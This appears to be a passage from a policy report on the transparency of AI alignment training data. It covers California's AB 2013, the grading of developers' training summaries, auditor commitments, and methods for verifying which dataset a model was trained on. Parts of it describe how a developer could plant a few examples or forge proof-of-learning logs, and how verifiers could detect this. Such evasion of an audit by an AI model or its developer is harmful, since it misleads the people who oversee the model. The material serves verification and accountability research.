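AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, and California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. The AI company xAI is challenging the disclosure requirement as compelled speech and a threat to its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28, so the disclosure requirement was still in force.

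### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a leading developer discloses about alignment data under the EU rules. OpenAI gave the amount of training text as a range, more than 10 trillion tokens. It named its own models GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, and said that specialized models may have generated examples for purposes such as safety and following instructions. It also said that the company and its vendors create data, some of it with experienced professionals.

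OpenAI did not say how many alignment examples there were or who checked them, and it gave no samples. The only screening it described was filtering for quality, safety, personal information and illegal content, and it did not claim that people reviewed the examples. By contrast, Solaiman and Dennison explained in 2021 how they wrote and checked a set of 80 answers, although they couldn't release most of it.

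Other major developers disclose about as much. Developers usually release a model with a system card or model card, which describes its abilities, tests and risks. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticizes OpenAI and Google for describing training data only very briefly in the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Google has since published EU summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, objects that a single Google document can cover a whole family of models whose training differed significantly. The lab found that Anthropic publishes separate summaries for related models, but it criticized the company for vague wording about when it collected data.

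Anthropic has been more open in its research. Kutasov and colleagues described step by step how they made their advice dataset. An outsider could follow the same method with another model, but couldn't check the data Anthropic used. The researchers also didn't claim that anyone had read every conversation.

Open developers release the examples themselves. Ai2, the nonprofit institute behind Olmo 3, has published the data for every stage of training, and the Apertus project has published its fine-tuning mixture. NVIDIA has released large collections of post-training examples for its Nemotron models. Outsiders can search these datasets, count what is in them and train on them, which they can't do with a summary.

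None of these three developers claims that people read every post-training example, and the datasets are too large for that to be practical. Spending three minutes on each of the 2,152,112 examples in Olmo 3's instruction set would take more than 100,000 hours. The exceptions are the tiny components of the Olmo and Apertus mixtures, which anyone could review in full, whether or not the developer did.

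The AI Accountability Lab also grades EU summaries from A+ to F, using a 242-measure method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found only five summaries when they searched in January 2026. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, along with 46 models that the lab believes are missing a required summary. These are some of its grades.

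| Model | Alignment data available to the public | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | The examples | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Large collections of examples | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A general description | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | A general description | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | A general description; methods for some research datasets | C | D+ |

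The grades reflect how well a summary would help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A provider could earn a high grade by listing its web sources in detail, even if it wrote almost nothing about how it chose or checked its alignment examples.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual scorecard, ranks training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Developers of open models scored above average. Four companies that sell mainly to businesses received about five times as many points as the other nine in the section on how they build their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The big developers ranked in the middle, and the index's creators suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

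### Whether the promised auditors will see the data

Outside auditors could read data that a company won't publish. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026.

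It is still unclear whether those auditors will see any training data. None of the companies' five dated commitments includes this access, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline without letting its auditor read a single example, although it could also grant access in the auditor's contract.

### Confirming that the reviewed file was the one used

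Even if an outsider is satisfied with the reviewed file, the developer might have trained the model on different data. In the invented case, the outsider can check this by repeating the training.

1. Compute the hash of the file and compare it with the published one.
2. Download the pretrained model from its original publisher. A copy from the developer won't do, because the developer could have trained it on other data first.
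3. Run the training with the recorded settings, seed and order of examples.
4. Compare the resulting weights with those of the released model.

At the speed reported for s1, retraining on the reviewed file takes about seven hours of processor time. The new weights may not match the originals exactly, because processors and software round numbers differently and small differences can grow during training. The outsider has to decide how large a difference to accept. One way is to train twice on the reviewed file to see how much the weights normally vary, then once more with ten examples replaced. If the replacement changes the weights no more than that, the comparison can't detect such a small substitution. This would be a serious limit, because ten planted examples can be enough to teach a simple behavior.

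Saving the weights at regular points during training allows a stricter test, called proof of learning. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains, the developer keeps a log of the weights and the data used between one saved point and the next. The log passes if, at every step i,

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the model's weights at one saved point, xᵢ is the data used next, and g is the training procedure. The verifier runs g from the saved weights and checks that the distance d between the result and the next saved weights is at most a tolerance ε. Each check starts from saved weights, so rounding errors have less time to build up.

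For a large model, a verifier can realistically repeat only some of the stretches of training in the log. If the log has 16 stretches, one of which is false, and the verifier checks four at random, the false one will escape detection 75% of the time. With a small dataset, rerunning everything takes only hours, so the verifier can check every stretch.

A dishonest developer could try to forge the log by finding approved examples that change the weights in almost the same way as the examples it really used. This is easier when the check tolerates larger differences in the weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the resulting contradiction, in which a model appears both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples.

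Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed two defenses against forgery. In one, the developer commits to its random seed before training. If the seed also fixes the order of the examples, the developer can't search afterward for an order that makes a forgery work. The other uses the fact that a model temporarily fits its most recent training examples unusually well. A verifier can check whether the saved weights show this effect for the examples the developer claims to have used. In their experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from research on proof of learning.

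These methods suit supervised fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the procedure Choi and colleagues proposed applies only when the developer knows all the data before training starts.

The methods also require the model's weights, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that companies may hesitate to share weights and training records for commercial reasons. Someone who can only prompt a model can try to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. That could support a claim that the developer used the reviewed examples, but it can't show that the developer used nothing else.

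Cryptography may eventually remove the need to hand over the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct.

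For the invented dataset, an auditor could ask how many refusals begin with the same sentence, or how many examples contain a particular name. These calculations can't replace a person's judgment of whether an example gives good advice. The technology is also at an early stage. Researchers are still measuring which parts of training require the most resources to prove, and one of the systems in the survey works only for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models.

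Even a perfect match proves only which file the developer used, not that anyone read it. Customers who use a model through an online service can't compare its weights, so they have to rely on someone with inside access to confirm that the service runs the model the auditor checked.

### Reasons to withhold the data

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything, the most serious being misuse. The record of changes is usually more dangerous than the final dataset. In the sample entry above, the finished example is a refusal, but the original text names a drug and a dose. A developer could publish the final text and show the original only to auditors. Attackers could also search a published dataset for situations it doesn't cover, but they can look for the same gaps by prompting the model.

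Trade secrecy is harder to assess from outside. In its lawsuit, xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that xAI hasn't identified any specific trade secret that the law would force it to reveal. The commercial risk is easier to see with a small alignment dataset, because a competitor could copy 1,000 published examples in seconds and save hundreds of hours of writing and review. That is a reason to withhold the examples, but not their hashes, their number or a description of how people reviewed them.

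Documentation should protect the privacy of reviewers, as well as of anyone whose real conversations appear in the dataset. For example, if several disabled readers reviewed a dataset's 40 examples about disability, their recorded objections might identify them even under code names. The developer could publish only totals for that group and let an auditor see the individual verdicts.

Some developers worry that if their test prompts are public, others will train models to pass them, and the results will no longer show how well those models behave in new situations. This is a good reason to keep the test prompts private, but a weak reason to hide the training examples, which shouldn't overlap with the test.

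Giving an auditor private access to the dataset would address most of these concerns. One person could read and judge all 1,000 invented examples in about 89 hours and then rerun the training in a day, so the work involved is a poor reason to refuse an audit.

But an audit only partly substitutes for publication, because the public has to trust an auditor whom the developer probably pays and who may overlook the same harms the developer does. When the examples are public, a doctor or a disabled user can object to a particular answer that every reviewer approved.

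The developer in the invented case could publish most of its dataset and give a reason for each example it withholds. Misuse and privacy are reasons to withhold particular examples, but they hardly apply to the 400 ordinary requests. An auditor could read the withheld examples and report how many there are and whether the reasons are sound. If the developer keeps the whole set secret for commercial reasons, it could still publish the standard, the record and the hashes, and let the auditor choose 50 examples at random for release. The auditor has to choose them because a developer would be tempted to pick its best examples.
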